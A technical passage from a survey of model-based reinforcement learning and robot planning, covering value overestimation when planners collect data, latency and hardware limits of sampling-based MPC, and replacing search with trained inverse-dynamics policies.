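Chang and colleagues attribute the lower return to the way both agents train their value functions. The target for each update includes Q(s′, π(s′)), the estimated value of taking the policy network's action π(s′) in the next state s′. When the planner collects the data, the stored actions can differ a lot from the policy's. The value function must therefore estimate the value of actions for which it has little data, and errors in those estimates enter the targets for other states. Computing the targets by search would remove the mismatch, but a batch of 256 samples would require 256 searches per update.

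An agent without a planner corrects an overestimate by trying the overrated action and getting a poor result. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a small graph to show how planning can prevent this correction. The graph has six states, two of them terminal, and the value estimate for one terminal state is too high. From the left side of the graph, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the route to a reward of 10, so it never visits the overrated state and the error remains in the value function. When the agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse terminal state. A greedy policy would have visited the overrated state and corrected the estimate.

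Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return of its policy network over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high on Hopper Stand, which has 4 action dimensions, and 231% too high on Dog Trot, which has 36. On two tasks with a 61-dimensional humanoid, they were 746% and 2,159% too high. Lin and colleagues also derived a bound on how much the gap between the planner's performance and the policy's can grow from one training round to the next. For γ = 0.99 and a three-step horizon, the bound allows the gap to grow about 66-fold per round, before counting any new errors. They acknowledge that the bound is quite loose, so the measured overestimates are much better evidence of the problem.

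Chang and colleagues measured overestimation against the return the agent gets when it acts with its planner. They reset the simulator to 50 recorded state-action pairs and ran each one forward 100 times. Adding search to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. Search helped only on Ant, where overestimation was lowest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less, but its errors remained high on the five tasks where its policy did better without search.

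### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues' remedy, MRS.Q, adds the same search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates wherever it evaluates a policy action, both in the training targets and in the terminal value of each rollout.

The ten networks start from different random weights and tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so taking the minimum of their estimates lowers the scores of unfamiliar states most. The lowest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 point in a familiar state and 20 points in an unfamiliar one, taking the minimum lowers the scores by about 1.5 and 31 points. It does not protect against errors that all ten networks share.

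MRS.Q also drops MR.Q's exploration noise, because the planner's actions already vary enough. It normalises the latent states as TD-MPC2 does, and gives more weight to predicting when an episode ends. Chang and colleagues trained every agent for a million environment steps on more than 50 tasks, with 10 random seeds per task. The table gives average scores. A Gym score of 1 matches TD3, an older model-free algorithm, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, with or without dexterous hands.

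| Agent | Search | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

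MRS.Q has the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, but its lead is clear only on HumanoidBench with hands. Its confidence interval overlaps MR.Q's on Gym and TD-MPC2's on HumanoidBench without hands. On the Control Suite it trails MR.Q, which does no search. On HumanoidBench with hands, adding search to MR.Q helped even without the extra value functions.

The team then tested variations of the method. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Using twenty gave little or no improvement over ten. Averaging the ten estimates when scoring rollouts, while keeping the minimum in training, lowered the score by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on HumanoidBench with hands. The planner therefore needs the minimum, the more cautious estimate, when choosing actions as well as in training. Using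 the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised its average score by 0.02 to 0.11 on each benchmark. It still scored only about 0.48 on Gym, far below MR.Q without search, so overestimation explains only part of the difference between the two agents.

Search also uses far more compute than the extra value functions. On HalfCheetah, training for a million steps took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with MR.Q and ten value functions, and 53 hours with MRS.Q. MRS.Q took about five times as long as MR.Q, and its average score on Gym was 5% higher.

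### Compounding error and objective mismatch

Researchers have traditionally blamed poor planning on prediction errors that grow along a rollout. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) studied when these errors grow. They trained one-step neural networks on 100 trajectories from simple linear systems whose stability they could set, and on three simulated robots. The system's dynamics affected error growth more than the choice of model did. The error soon leveled off in stable systems but grew rapidly in systems near instability.

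Suppose each prediction step multiplies the existing error by ρ and adds a new error of 1. If ρ = 0.5, the error is 1.75 after three steps and never exceeds 2. If ρ = 1.1, it is 3.3 after three steps and about 164 after 30. Most MPC studies at the time planned 20 to 30 steps ahead, so an unstable system could easily ruin their predictions. TD-MPC2 and MR.Q plan only three steps ahead, so errors have little time to compound. Compounding error helps explain why planners keep their horizons short, but it cannot easily explain why the same three-step search helps one agent and hurts another with similar errors.

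*Objective mismatch* is closer to Chang and colleagues' finding. Engineers train a model to predict the next state well on average, but a planner needs it to rank candidate plans correctly. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether better predictions go with higher reward, using 1,000 models of a cart-pole and 2,400 of a half-cheetah. Models that fitted expert data better tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear relation on data that covered the whole state space.

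Lambert and colleagues also took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without worsening its predictions. The reward fell to 98 while the model's fit to its validation data improved slightly. They then tried giving more weight in training to data near the best trajectory, which helped with small datasets but requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the many remedies that followed in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

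The 2020 experiments used PETS, a planner from 2018 that combines CEM with an ensemble of dynamics networks. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state, and the planner averages a candidate's score over the ensemble. Averaging four networks with independent errors would halve σ_e. In the example with evenly spread errors, that would raise the real share of the winner's lead from 50% to 80%. Networks trained on similar data share some errors, so the actual gain is smaller. Still, Evers and colleagues improved BMPC by adding dynamics networks.

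Dynamics ensembles address errors in the rollout, and MRS.Q's minimum addresses those in the terminal value. A planner with no value function, like PlaNet, can exploit only errors in its dynamics and reward models. In a three-step planner, most of the score comes from the value function, so its errors are the larger danger.

### Keeping the policy close to the planner

Another group of remedies reduces the mismatch that makes the value function unreliable. Lin and colleagues' TD-M(PC)² adds one term to the loss that trains TD-MPC2's policy:

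$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\,\big].$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps the policy somewhat random. The new third term favours actions that the planner was likely to choose in that state, according to its stored action distribution μ. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra planning. Across 14 HumanoidBench tasks with hands, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return by the end of training. A version that simply imitated the stored actions did almost as well on the two tasks where the team tried it.

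BMPC trains its policy only to imitate the planner. Stored plans go out of date as the model improves, so after every ten updates BMPC replans 20 stored states, equivalent to 0.8% of the training samples, compared with about 99% in earlier methods of this type. On seven tasks with many action dimensions, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 environment steps to reach a return of 795, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000.

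Wang and colleagues also tested why imitation helps. When they gave TD-MPC2 an imitation policy that only suggested candidates to the planner, performance on Dog Run and Humanoid Run did not improve. It improved when they also used the new policy to train the value function. This supports Chang and colleagues' diagnosis, because better candidates did not help until the scores also became more reliable.

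In Chang and colleagues' runs, TD-M(PC)² doubled TD-MPC2's score on HumanoidBench with hands, as Lin and colleagues also found. Without hands, both TD-M(PC)² and BMPC scored lower than TD-MPC2. Chang and colleagues suggest that the planner is an unstable target to imitate, because its actions changed much more during training than the policy's did. *GEM-MPC* (2026) similarly argues that a stored plan depends on the model and value function used to make it, whereas a recorded transition stays valid. BMPC replans to keep its targets up to date, but the agent never executes the new plans, so real experience may never correct their errors.

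Imitation also has a theoretical limit. *DPMPC* (2026) splits the value error into a fitting error and an error from learning the value of the policy instead of the planner. The second error disappears only if the policy and planner choose actions with the same probabilities. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian cannot match the planner, whose actions follow a mixture of Gaussians, so the paper uses a diffusion model as the policy. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) changes the policy's loss, the value function's training targets, and the planner's terminal value.

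### Penalising uncertain rollouts

Evers and colleagues reduce the risk from unexecuted plans by penalising those whose scores are uncertain. Their agent's four dynamics networks and two value networks give eight estimates of each plan's return. When it replans stored states, it subtracts a penalty from the average:

$$\text{score} \;=\; \text{mean} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{8}}.$$

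With their setting of β = 10, a plan whose eight estimates have a standard deviation of 6 points loses about 21 points. The policy then learns from plans that the networks agree on. The penalty does not apply when the agent acts, so it can still try uncertain actions and learn from the results.

The penalty helped on tasks where an episode can end early, such as when the robot falls, and did not help on the others. On a humanoid walking task, β = 10 worked best of the five values tested, and β = 30 helped less but was still better than no penalty. MRS.Q shows a similar pattern. The minimum helped a lot on Gym and HumanoidBench with hands, and hardly at all on the Control Suite, where episodes do not end early. Chang and colleagues suggest that the Control Suite's smoother rewards may also play a part.

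Evers and colleagues apply the penalty only to tasks that can end early, but have not tested that rule on other benchmarks.

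## Real-time limits: parallel hardware, delay and other uses of the same compute

Most of the experiments described so far ran in simulators that pause while the planner computes. A real robot keeps moving, so its planner has a deadline. How much it can search in time depends on how much of the search the hardware can do in parallel, and a late plan may suit a state the robot is no longer in.

### Sequential steps take the time

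Dierking and colleagues approximate planning time with a formula. In the notation used so far, it is

$$T \;\approx\; (N_{\text{settle}} + H)\,\tau(R N) \;+\; \tau_{\text{host}} \;+\; \tau_{\text{forward}}.$$

τ(RN) is the time a GPU needs to advance a batch of R × N simulated worlds by one step. R is the number of versions of the world in which the planner tries each candidate plan (1 for an ordinary planner). N_settle is the number of extra simulation steps before the scored part of the rollout. The last two terms cover work on the CPU and the simulator's forward pass. A planner that refines its plan I times repeats the rollouts I times.

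Extra samples affect only τ, which grows slowly as long as the graphics processor has idle capacity. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, Dierking and colleagues needed 34.3 ms to plan with 256 worlds on a block-pushing task. The same setup can run about 14,000 worlds within the 100 ms cycle of a 10 Hz planner, so 55 times as many worlds take at most about three times as long. Planning time also depends on the software. Hydrax, an earlier program for the same kind of planning, took 164.2 ms with 256 worlds.

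Once the processor is fully used, planning time grows in proportion to the number of extra samples. The comparison of planning rates on the pushing task used 13,500 samples at 10 Hz, 28,000 at 5 Hz and 75,000 at 2 Hz, or 135,000 to 150,000 samples per second.

In *MPPI-Generic*, Vlahov, Gibson and colleagues (2024) measured the whole curve for a much simpler model, a wheeled robot steering through a map of obstacles with a 100-step horizon. They timed several MPPI programs on the same problem. The table gives the milliseconds per plan on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer, for their own program, which runs on the GPU, and for Nav2, which runs on the CPU.

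| Samples (N) | 128 | 512 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI-Generic (graphics processor) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Nav2 (ordinary processor) | 2.7 | 10.1 | 87 | 170 |

From the start, Nav2's run time grows in proportion to the number of samples. On the graphics processor, going from 128 samples to 512 adds only 16% to the run time, but going from 4,096 to 16,384 multiplies it by 3.9, so by then the processor is fully used.

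The same number of model calls can therefore take very different amounts of time. One iteration of 512 samples takes 0.73 ms on this computer, whereas four iterations of 128 take about 2.5 ms. Several iterations can still find a better plan than one large batch, but small batches are wasteful. In the earlier invented example, where the starting error is 10 and q = 0.5, four iterations of 128 samples give an error bound of 2.3, while three iterations of 512 give 2.0 in less time, about 2.2 ms. A sensible rule is to raise N until planning time starts to climb, then use the remaining time for more iterations and a longer horizon.

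Work outside the rollouts can take up most of the planning time. TorchRL, a Python library that also runs MPPI on GPUs, took around 28 ms per plan on a fast desktop computer, almost regardless of the number of samples. It ran faster with an old, weak GPU and a fast CPU than with a much stronger GPU and a slower CPU. Here, τ_host was the largest term in the planning-time formula.

The vehicle model in these tests is a few equations. A neural network with millions of parameters does far more arithmetic per call, so a given processor should reach its parallel capacity at a smaller N. Delay also depends on the number of sequential calls, which the sample count doesn't show. If one batched call took 1 ms, TD-MPC2's 18 sequential calls would take 18 ms, and LeWorldModel's 150 on Push-T would take 150 ms, although that plan supplies 25 actions.

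### Faster hardware for the same search

Other hardware can shorten the calculation without changing the algorithm. Desai, Plancher and Bahar (2026), in *Real-Time, Energy-Efficient, Sampling-Based Optimal Control via FPGA Acceleration*, built MPPI into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured for one calculation. A graphics processor has to synchronise its many threads between generating noise, rolling out, scoring and averaging. The FPGA design overlaps these four stages, so each one starts on the first results from the previous stage while that stage is still running.

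The team used a racing-car task to compare the chip with a graphics processor running MPPI-Generic and with an ordinary processor. The car had to follow five random tracks from 11 starting points each, with 20 repeats and the same planner settings on every device.

| Device | Time per plan (ms) | Energy per plan (mJ) | Average tracking error (cm) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 17.37 | 80.16 | 61.6 | 93% |
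| Graphics processor | 7.24 | 37.44 | 48.6 | 95% |
| FPGA | 2.33 | 14.90 | 47.6 | 96% |

Cutting the planning time from 17 ms to 7 ms reduced the tracking error by 21%, but cutting it again to 2 ms reduced the error by only another 2%. Lower latency therefore seems to bring diminishing returns too, at least for this car at this speed. The FPGA also uses a simpler random number generator and different arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The FPGA's clearest advantage is its lower energy use, which matters for a battery-powered robot.

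### What a late plan costs

A planner computes each plan from a measured state, and the machine keeps following its previous command until the new plan is ready. At speed v and latency L, the machine moves about v × L in that time. A car at 10 m/s with a 50 ms planner is half a metre past its measured position when the new plan takes effect.

Suppose that each refinement iteration halves the error in a plan, starting from 8 cm, and that the robot drifts 1 cm from the assumed state during each iteration. If the two errors simply add, the total is 5 cm after one iteration, 4 cm after two or three, 4.5 cm after four and 6.1 cm after six. The robot therefore acts most accurately after two or three iterations, even though further iterations keep improving the plan.

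Khazoom, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Solution Accuracy for Fast Whole-body Model Predictive Control of Legged Robots*, measured a curve of this shape on a humanoid. Their planner uses derivatives instead of random samples. In each control cycle it approximately solves a simplified version of the planning problem, with a fixed number of inner iterations. More iterations give a better plan, but later, as in CEM or MPPI.

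They simulated 500 walks of six seconds with random speed commands. A walk succeeded if the robot neither fell nor broke a minimum distance between its feet, and the best controller managed 255 successes. The following results are for a model with 25 ms time steps:

- Without any computation delay, success increased with the number of inner iterations, which the team varied from 20 to 200.
- With realistic delay, success rose from 20 to 30 iterations and then declined.
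- Building and solving the simplified problem a second time in each cycle gave 13% more successes without delay. With delay, it brought the total down to 0.02 of the best controller's, or about five walks out of 500.

At 30 iterations, however, the controller succeeded 17% more often with delay than without it. Khazoom and colleagues traced this to the motors' feedback, which pulls each joint towards a target position. When a plan is older, its targets lie further from the actual joint positions, so the motors correct more strongly. The improvement may have more to do with how that feedback was tuned than with planning.

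Model errors also reduced the value of extra computation. The team randomly changed the mass, centre of mass and inertia of each part of the simulated robot and ignored delay. Going beyond 20 iterations could raise success by 51% with an accurate model, but by only 21% with changes of up to 40%. The possible gain also fell with a coarser model, from 67% with 20 ms steps to 1% with 50 ms steps.

On the physical robot, planning twice as often did not make up for a coarser model. With the 50 ms model, the robot planned at up to 200 Hz and walked at up to 0.8 m/s. With the 25 ms model, it planned at 90 Hz but walked at up to 1.1 m/s and coped much better with pushes and rough ground.

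*CLIS-MPPI* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured the effect of delay on a sampling-based planner controlling a real six-joint robot arm. The arm had to pass through a narrow gap between a box and a wall to reach a cube. MPPI simulated 50 rollouts of 12 steps and took an average of 87.5 ms per plan in a 100 ms control cycle. In 87.5 ms, a joint at its speed limit of 0.2 radians per second turns by 0.0175 radians, which moves a point half a metre from the joint by about 9 mm. The planned motions typically avoided collisions in the simulator, but the arm hit the wall in two of five real runs.

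Their method, CLIS-MPPI, treats the delay as uncertainty about the starting state, in three steps:

1. Each rollout starts from a slightly different state, drawn at random around the measured one. The spread reflects how far the arm could have moved during a typical delay.
2. The planner looks at how the controls in good rollouts varied with their states, and fits a straight-line rule to this relationship.
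3. At execution, the controller measures the state again and uses the rule to correct the planned command.

With the same planning time, the arm avoided collisions in all five runs, but the difference between two collisions in five runs and none could easily be chance. The better evidence is that the arm followed its predicted motion more closely. The typical error in joint position fell from 0.100 to 0.017 radians, although Liu and Chen compared only one representative plain-MPPI run this way. They did not test the random starting states and the correction rule separately, so either one may account for most of the gain. The random states are centred on the measured state, not on where the arm is heading, so the correction rule must handle the predictable part of its movement.

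### Planning from a predicted state

The simplest way to compensate for a known delay is forward prediction. The controller knows which commands the machine will follow while the planner works, so it runs the model forward over that interval and plans from the predicted state. This also makes a longer search worthwhile. In the example with the drifting robot, if forward prediction removes 80% of the drift, the best number of iterations rises from two or three to five, and the total error falls from 4 cm to 1.25 cm.

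Luo, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Computation without Input Delay*, applied the idea to robot arms. Their controller predicts the next state, solves the planning problem for it one step early, and stores the answer until the arm reaches that state. They reported improvements in response speed of up to 90% over a standard controller that starts planning only when it needs the next action.

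Forward prediction cannot account for a push or gust that arrives during the delay. In a simulation from *Robustness of Prediction Based Delay Compensation for Nonlinear Systems* (2011), a controller used prediction to compensate for delay while steering a moving point around a circle under random disturbances. It stayed stable, but the point's deviation from the circle grew in proportion to the longest delay allowed. That linear growth depended on the system being stable without control. In an unstable system, small errors multiply, so the deviation should grow faster.

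When the model is learned, forward prediction also starts every candidate from a state that already contains the model's errors, because it uses the same model as the rollouts. The extra model steps need little arithmetic, since they advance one state instead of hundreds, but they run in sequence and add to the latency.

Engineers also run the controller faster than the planner. Dierking and colleagues' planner produces a smooth curve of future commands and replaces it whenever a new one is ready, while the controller reads commands off the latest curve at a higher rate. Khazoom and colleagues use three levels, with the planner running at 90 to 200 Hz, another layer interpolating its output at 1,000 Hz, and the motors correcting their positions at 20,000 Hz. This keeps the motion smooth and lets the motors react to small errors at once, but the machine responds to a changed goal or a moved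 obstacle only when the next plan arrives.

Planning more often therefore leaves less compute for samples in each plan. Dierking and colleagues tested this tradeoff on the pushing task in simulation by giving the planner wrong values for the block's mass and friction. At 10 Hz with 13,500 samples, the robot tracked its target well over a broad range of wrong values. Tracking errors grew at 5 Hz and 2 Hz, even though the planner had up to 5.6 times as many samples. Raising the rate to 20 Hz brought no measurable benefit. More frequent measurements corrected for errors in the model up to a point, and extra samples did not make up for measuring less often.

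### Other uses for the same rollouts

*Do My Samples Help?* examines whether a planner with a real-time budget should use it to simulate more candidates. The planner could instead simulate each candidate in several versions of the world and average the costs. With R versions and N candidates, it runs R × N simulations, so under a fixed budget, increasing one means reducing the other. It could also use simulation steps to make the starting state more accurate. The paper compares these uses on a real Franka robot arm, in three tasks with different sources of error.

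In the Push-to-Track task, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to follow a moving target. A camera system estimates the block's position, but the arm often blocks the view and the estimate drifts. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements, gives a best estimate of the position and its uncertainty. The team compared two ways of using 9,600 worlds: testing 9,600 candidates on the best estimate, or testing 600 candidates on each of 16 plausible block positions drawn from the filter.

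Over 20 real trials per method, using the 16 positions gave a lower position error than using one estimate, with both CEM and predictive sampling as the planner. With one estimate, predictive sampling made aggressive corrections and could overshoot when the estimate drifted, while CEM could get stuck making small adjustments to the block's alignment. With predictive sampling, the 16 positions also made the block's rotation more reliable.

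The best of N draws improves slowly as N grows, which helps explain why the trade worked. The best of 9,600 normally distributed candidates is about 3.8 standard deviations better than the average, and the best of 600 is still about 3.1 better. The planner gave up about a fifth of that advantage, and in exchange its scores no longer depended on a single block position that might be wrong.

In simulation, increasing the number of positions from 4 to 16 or 32 generally helped, with diminishing returns. Drawing the positions with about three times the filter's spread worked best, and narrower or much wider spreads increased the error. Averaging the costs consistently beat two alternatives that gave more weight to the candidates' worst or best outcomes.

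**Balance-to-Track.** The arm holds a rimless plate and must keep a ball on it while making the ball follow a target that moves in a circle. Cameras track the ball accurately, but when the planner starts a simulation from the measured state, the simulated ball is not yet rolling consistently with its contact on the plate, so it moves at a different speed from the real one. The team let the simulation run for a few *settling steps* before scoring so that the ball could start rolling properly.

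With five or fewer settling steps, the simulated ball rolled too slowly and the robot reacted too late. With 10 to 15 steps, simulated and real motion matched well enough for reliable tracking. With 25, the simulated ball ran too far ahead. With 12 steps, 1,200 samples and a planning rate of 20 Hz, the robot kept the ball on the plate and followed the target reliably for two minutes. Its longest run lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds.

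Dropping the settling steps freed enough compute for more candidates and a planning rate of about 40 Hz, but the robot could not track the target stably. Each candidate started from a ball that rolled wrongly, so comparing more candidates more often could not fix the problem. Scaling up the ball's estimated spin did not fix it either.

**Puck Striking.** The arm hits a puck once, and the puck slides until friction stops it. The robot cannot correct the puck's path after the strike, so the planner needs an accurate friction value. The puck stopped well short of the target when that value was far too low and went well past it when the value was far too high. The team then replaced 4,000 candidates on one friction value with 400 candidates on each of ten values spread across the whole range. This reduced the average miss only slightly, presumably because no single strike suits both a slippery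 and a sticky table.

Accuracy improved much more when the robot learned from its strikes. After each strike, the planner compares the path predicted under each friction value with the path the puck took, and gives more weight to the values that predicted it well. Once the evidence clearly supports one range of values, the planner halves the number of friction values, uses the freed samples to double the number of candidates, and draws new friction values from a narrower range around the best estimate. The extra worlds were mainly useful for estimating friction.

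Dierking and colleagues recommend starting with enough candidates to search properly and moving compute elsewhere only when there is a measurable failure to fix. Disturbing one part of the simulation at a time, such as the block's position or the friction, can show which error matters. They tested three tabletop tasks with one arm and note that several errors can occur together in practice.

The study plans in a physics simulator, so only part of it transfers directly to learned models. The timing argument transfers because a network also advances a batch of candidates one step at a time. Settling steps have no direct equivalent because they repair a flaw in how a simulator starts a contact. The underlying problem is a starting state that lacks information about motion, and this can also affect a learned model given a single camera image, which does not show how fast a ball is spinning.

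A learned model also has no friction setting to vary. The closest counterpart is an ensemble of networks, such as the four dynamics networks in EfficientTDMPC. Averaging over several possible starting states should transfer more easily to a learned model, since a planner can roll out each candidate from several encoded states in one batch. However, the encoder would have to output a measure of uncertainty, which an encoder that outputs a single latent state does not provide.

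## Replacing or rationing search with a trained policy

A planner searches again at every decision, even when it has already solved nearly the same problem thousands of times. *Amortisation* moves that search into training, before the robot runs, by teaching a network to output directly the action that a planner would otherwise have to find in every control cycle. The imitated plans in Fu and Ning's experiments are an example.

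### A network in place of the planner

Nguyen and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's planner with a *goal-conditioned inverse dynamics model* (GC-IDM). An inverse dynamics model predicts which action leads from one state to another. GC-IDM takes the encodings of the current and goal images and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. It has about 1.5 million parameters, a tenth as many as LeWorldModel.

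The network learns from the recordings that LeWorldModel was trained on:

1. Pick a moment in a recorded episode and a number of steps h between 1 and 50.
2. Treat the image h steps later as the goal.
3. Train the network to predict the action recorded at the chosen moment.

Any state that the recorded behaviour reached can serve as a goal, so the data need no rewards or task labels. The world model stays frozen, and training takes about 20 minutes per task on one GPU. At each step of controlling the robot, GC-IDM encodes a new image and runs once, with no rollouts.

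The table compares it with CEM on the same frozen model, with CEM using 300 samples, 30 iterations and a horizon of 5. The first two columns of success rates are averages over three seeds of 200 episodes each. The third gives the best result from a separate sweep of CEM settings.

| Task | GC-IDM success (%) | CEM success (%) | Best CEM setting in the sweep (%) | GC-IDM, seconds per episode | CEM, seconds per episode |
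|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 100.0 | 84.0 | 86 | 0.28 | 10.5 |
| Reacher | 99.7 | 70.3 | 76 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Cube | 98.7 | 67.0 | 68 | 9.2 | 20.1 |
| Push-T | 84.2 | 82.5 | 90 | 0.32 | 10.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues also tested each task with 50 episodes per seed, as in the original LeWorldModel evaluation. GC-IDM matched or beat CEM in seven of the eight combinations of task and test size. CEM led only on Push-T with 50 episodes, by 89.3% to 84.7%, a gap within the variation between seeds.

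GC-IDM was 100 to 130 times faster per decision than CEM. On TwoRooms, GC-IDM took about 2 ms per decision and CEM took 207 ms, with the time for each CEM plan divided across the 25 actions it supplies. Whole episodes speed up less when the simulator is slow. A Cube episode takes about 9 seconds with GC-IDM, almost all of it physics and rendering, so the episode is only 2.2 times faster than with CEM.

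The network's accuracy at predicting actions is a poor guide to how well it controls. Nguyen and colleagues first built an inverse model that recovered the action between two consecutive latent states, and it explained 99.3% of the variance in the recorded actions. For control, they drew a straight line through latent space from the start to the goal and decoded an action for each segment. This succeeded in 34% of TwoRooms episodes, because the real route bends through a doorway. Correcting the path with the world model and trying ten candidates raised success to 48%, while CEM reached 87%. GC-IDM explains only 20% of the variance in the actions on the same task but succeeds in every episode. Its individual predictions are poor, but they point the right way on average, and it uses a new image at the next step to correct each error.

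On Push-T, the network's success rate falls from 94% when the goal is 5 steps away to 70% when it is 50 steps away, while on the other tasks it stays at 93% or higher. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to Push-T's longer sequences of contact, where an action that looks locally sensible can leave the pusher on the wrong side of the block. For tasks where mistakes are hard to undo, they suggest using GC-IDM to propose actions quickly and CEM to correct them occasionally. All four tasks have between two and five action dimensions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the network would control a humanoid.

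### More search did not close the gap

Nguyen and colleagues tried 12 other budgets for CEM in case its default was too small. They combined 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 samples with 2, 5, 10 or 30 iterations, giving 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan, or 300 to 150,000 model calls. They ran 100 episodes at each setting, with one seed.

CEM's success rate levelled off at 86% on TwoRooms, 68% on Cube and 76% on Reacher, and no CEM setting on any task was both faster and more successful than GC-IDM. On Push-T, the best CEM setting reached 90%, compared with 84% for GC-IDM, but took 35 times as long per episode. The true lead is probably smaller, because that 90% is the highest of 12 measurements, each with a standard error of about 3 points.

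Changing the planner did not help much either. With library default settings, iCEM was the best search method on TwoRooms and Cube, at 87.5% and 70.5%, and plain CEM was best on the other two tasks. MPPI did worse than both on every task.

The sweep did not vary how often CEM replanned. Every CEM controller carried out a full 25-action plan before receiving a new image, so it received two images in a 50-step episode, while GC-IDM received 50. More samples and iterations cannot correct an error that appears after the plan has started. Replanning at every step would have given CEM the same feedback as GC-IDM, but at about 5 seconds per plan, an episode would have taken more than four minutes. The plateaus therefore show the limit of search with infrequent feedback, and GC-IDM's advantage combines less computation per decision with more frequent decisions.

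### When the training run pays for itself

If training costs C seconds, and an episode takes c_s seconds with search and c_p seconds with the policy, the policy has paid for itself after

$$n^{*} \;=\; \frac{C}{c_s - c_p}$$

episodes. On TwoRooms, C is 20 minutes or 1,200 seconds, and the policy saves 10.5 − 0.28 ≈ 10.2 seconds per episode, so n* is about 117. The other three tasks give between 110 and 115. Evaluating CEM on 200 TwoRooms episodes takes 35 minutes, which is already longer than training the network that replaces it.

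The break-even point depends on how long the search takes. Maes and colleagues used 10 iterations on TwoRooms instead of 30. If planning time is proportional to the number of iterations, the time saved drops to about 3.3 seconds and the break-even point rises to about 360 episodes. Either break-even point is low for a robot that repeats a task all day.

The calculation leaves out data collection and world-model training, since both controllers need them. It also assumes that the task stays the same. An engineer who wants the arm to avoid a new obstacle can add a term to a planner's score and use it immediately, whereas GC-IDM accepts only a goal image and a step count, so it would need new training and perhaps new data. GC-IDM would also need retraining whenever the encoder is retrained, because it takes the encoder's output as input. Search is therefore the better choice for tasks that an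 engineer runs a few dozen times or changes often.

### The same comparison with equal feedback

*Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers that receive new images equally often. Its method, Hindsight Inverse JEPA Planning (HIJP), trains the encoder, the latent dynamics model and an inverse model together. During training, it also feeds the inverse model's predicted action into the dynamics model and penalises any difference between the predicted state and the state that actually followed.

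To plan, HIJP's inverse model proposes a block of actions, its dynamics model predicts where they lead, and the inverse model proposes the next block from there. Five rounds produce a 25-action plan with 5 calls to each model, whereas CEM makes 45,000 calls to the dynamics model. Like CEM, HIJP carries out the entire plan before it observes again.

The team placed goals 10, 25, 50 and 75 steps ahead and ran 50 episodes per task at each distance. They then switched off the inverse model and ran CEM on HIJP's own encoder and dynamics model. The table gives average success over the four distances, with LeWorldModel's CEM controller for reference.

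| Task | HIJP (%) | CEM on HIJP's model (%) | CEM on LeWorldModel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Push-T | 69.5 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Cube | 96.5 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| Average | 82.5 | 69.3 | 69.8 |

Less frequent feedback cannot explain CEM's lower scores here, so the trained policy accounts for the 13-point gap. CEM does about equally well on the two models, which suggests that HIJP's extra training losses helped the policy but did little for search. CEM still scored higher than HIJP on some tasks. It reached 98% on Reacher with goals 50 steps ahead, compared with 92% for HIJP, and CEM on LeWorldModel reached 88% on Push-T with goals 25 steps ahead, compared with 80% for HIJP.

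Du and colleagues also tracked the distance from the real state to the goal in latent space, with goals 75 steps ahead. HIJP finished closer to the goal than CEM on all four tasks, including TwoRooms, even though CEM chooses plans by minimising the predicted value of this distance. Either CEM failed to find good plans or its plans worked better in the model than in the simulator. The policy partly avoids the second problem because it imitates recorded actions, which keeps it near states in the model's training data.

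Planning ran 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than LeWorldModel's on an RTX 4090, a much smaller gain than the 4,500-fold drop in model calls. CEM runs its calls in large parallel batches, and the measured time presumably also includes work that both methods share, such as encoding and rendering images.

Not every imitation policy can replace the search. Du and colleagues trained a standard goal-conditioned policy on the same recordings as HIJP. It succeeded in every TwoRooms episode but in only 1% of Reacher episodes, where the recordings contain almost random actions. HIJP scored 81.5% on Reacher.

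### Searching around a good proposal

A policy can also supply the candidates for a search instead of replacing it. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) measured how much search is still needed when the candidates are good. They used two simulated robots, an ant with 8 joints and OP3, a small humanoid with 20. The robots had to walk forward, walk backward, or reach a series of target poses drawn from a set of thousands.

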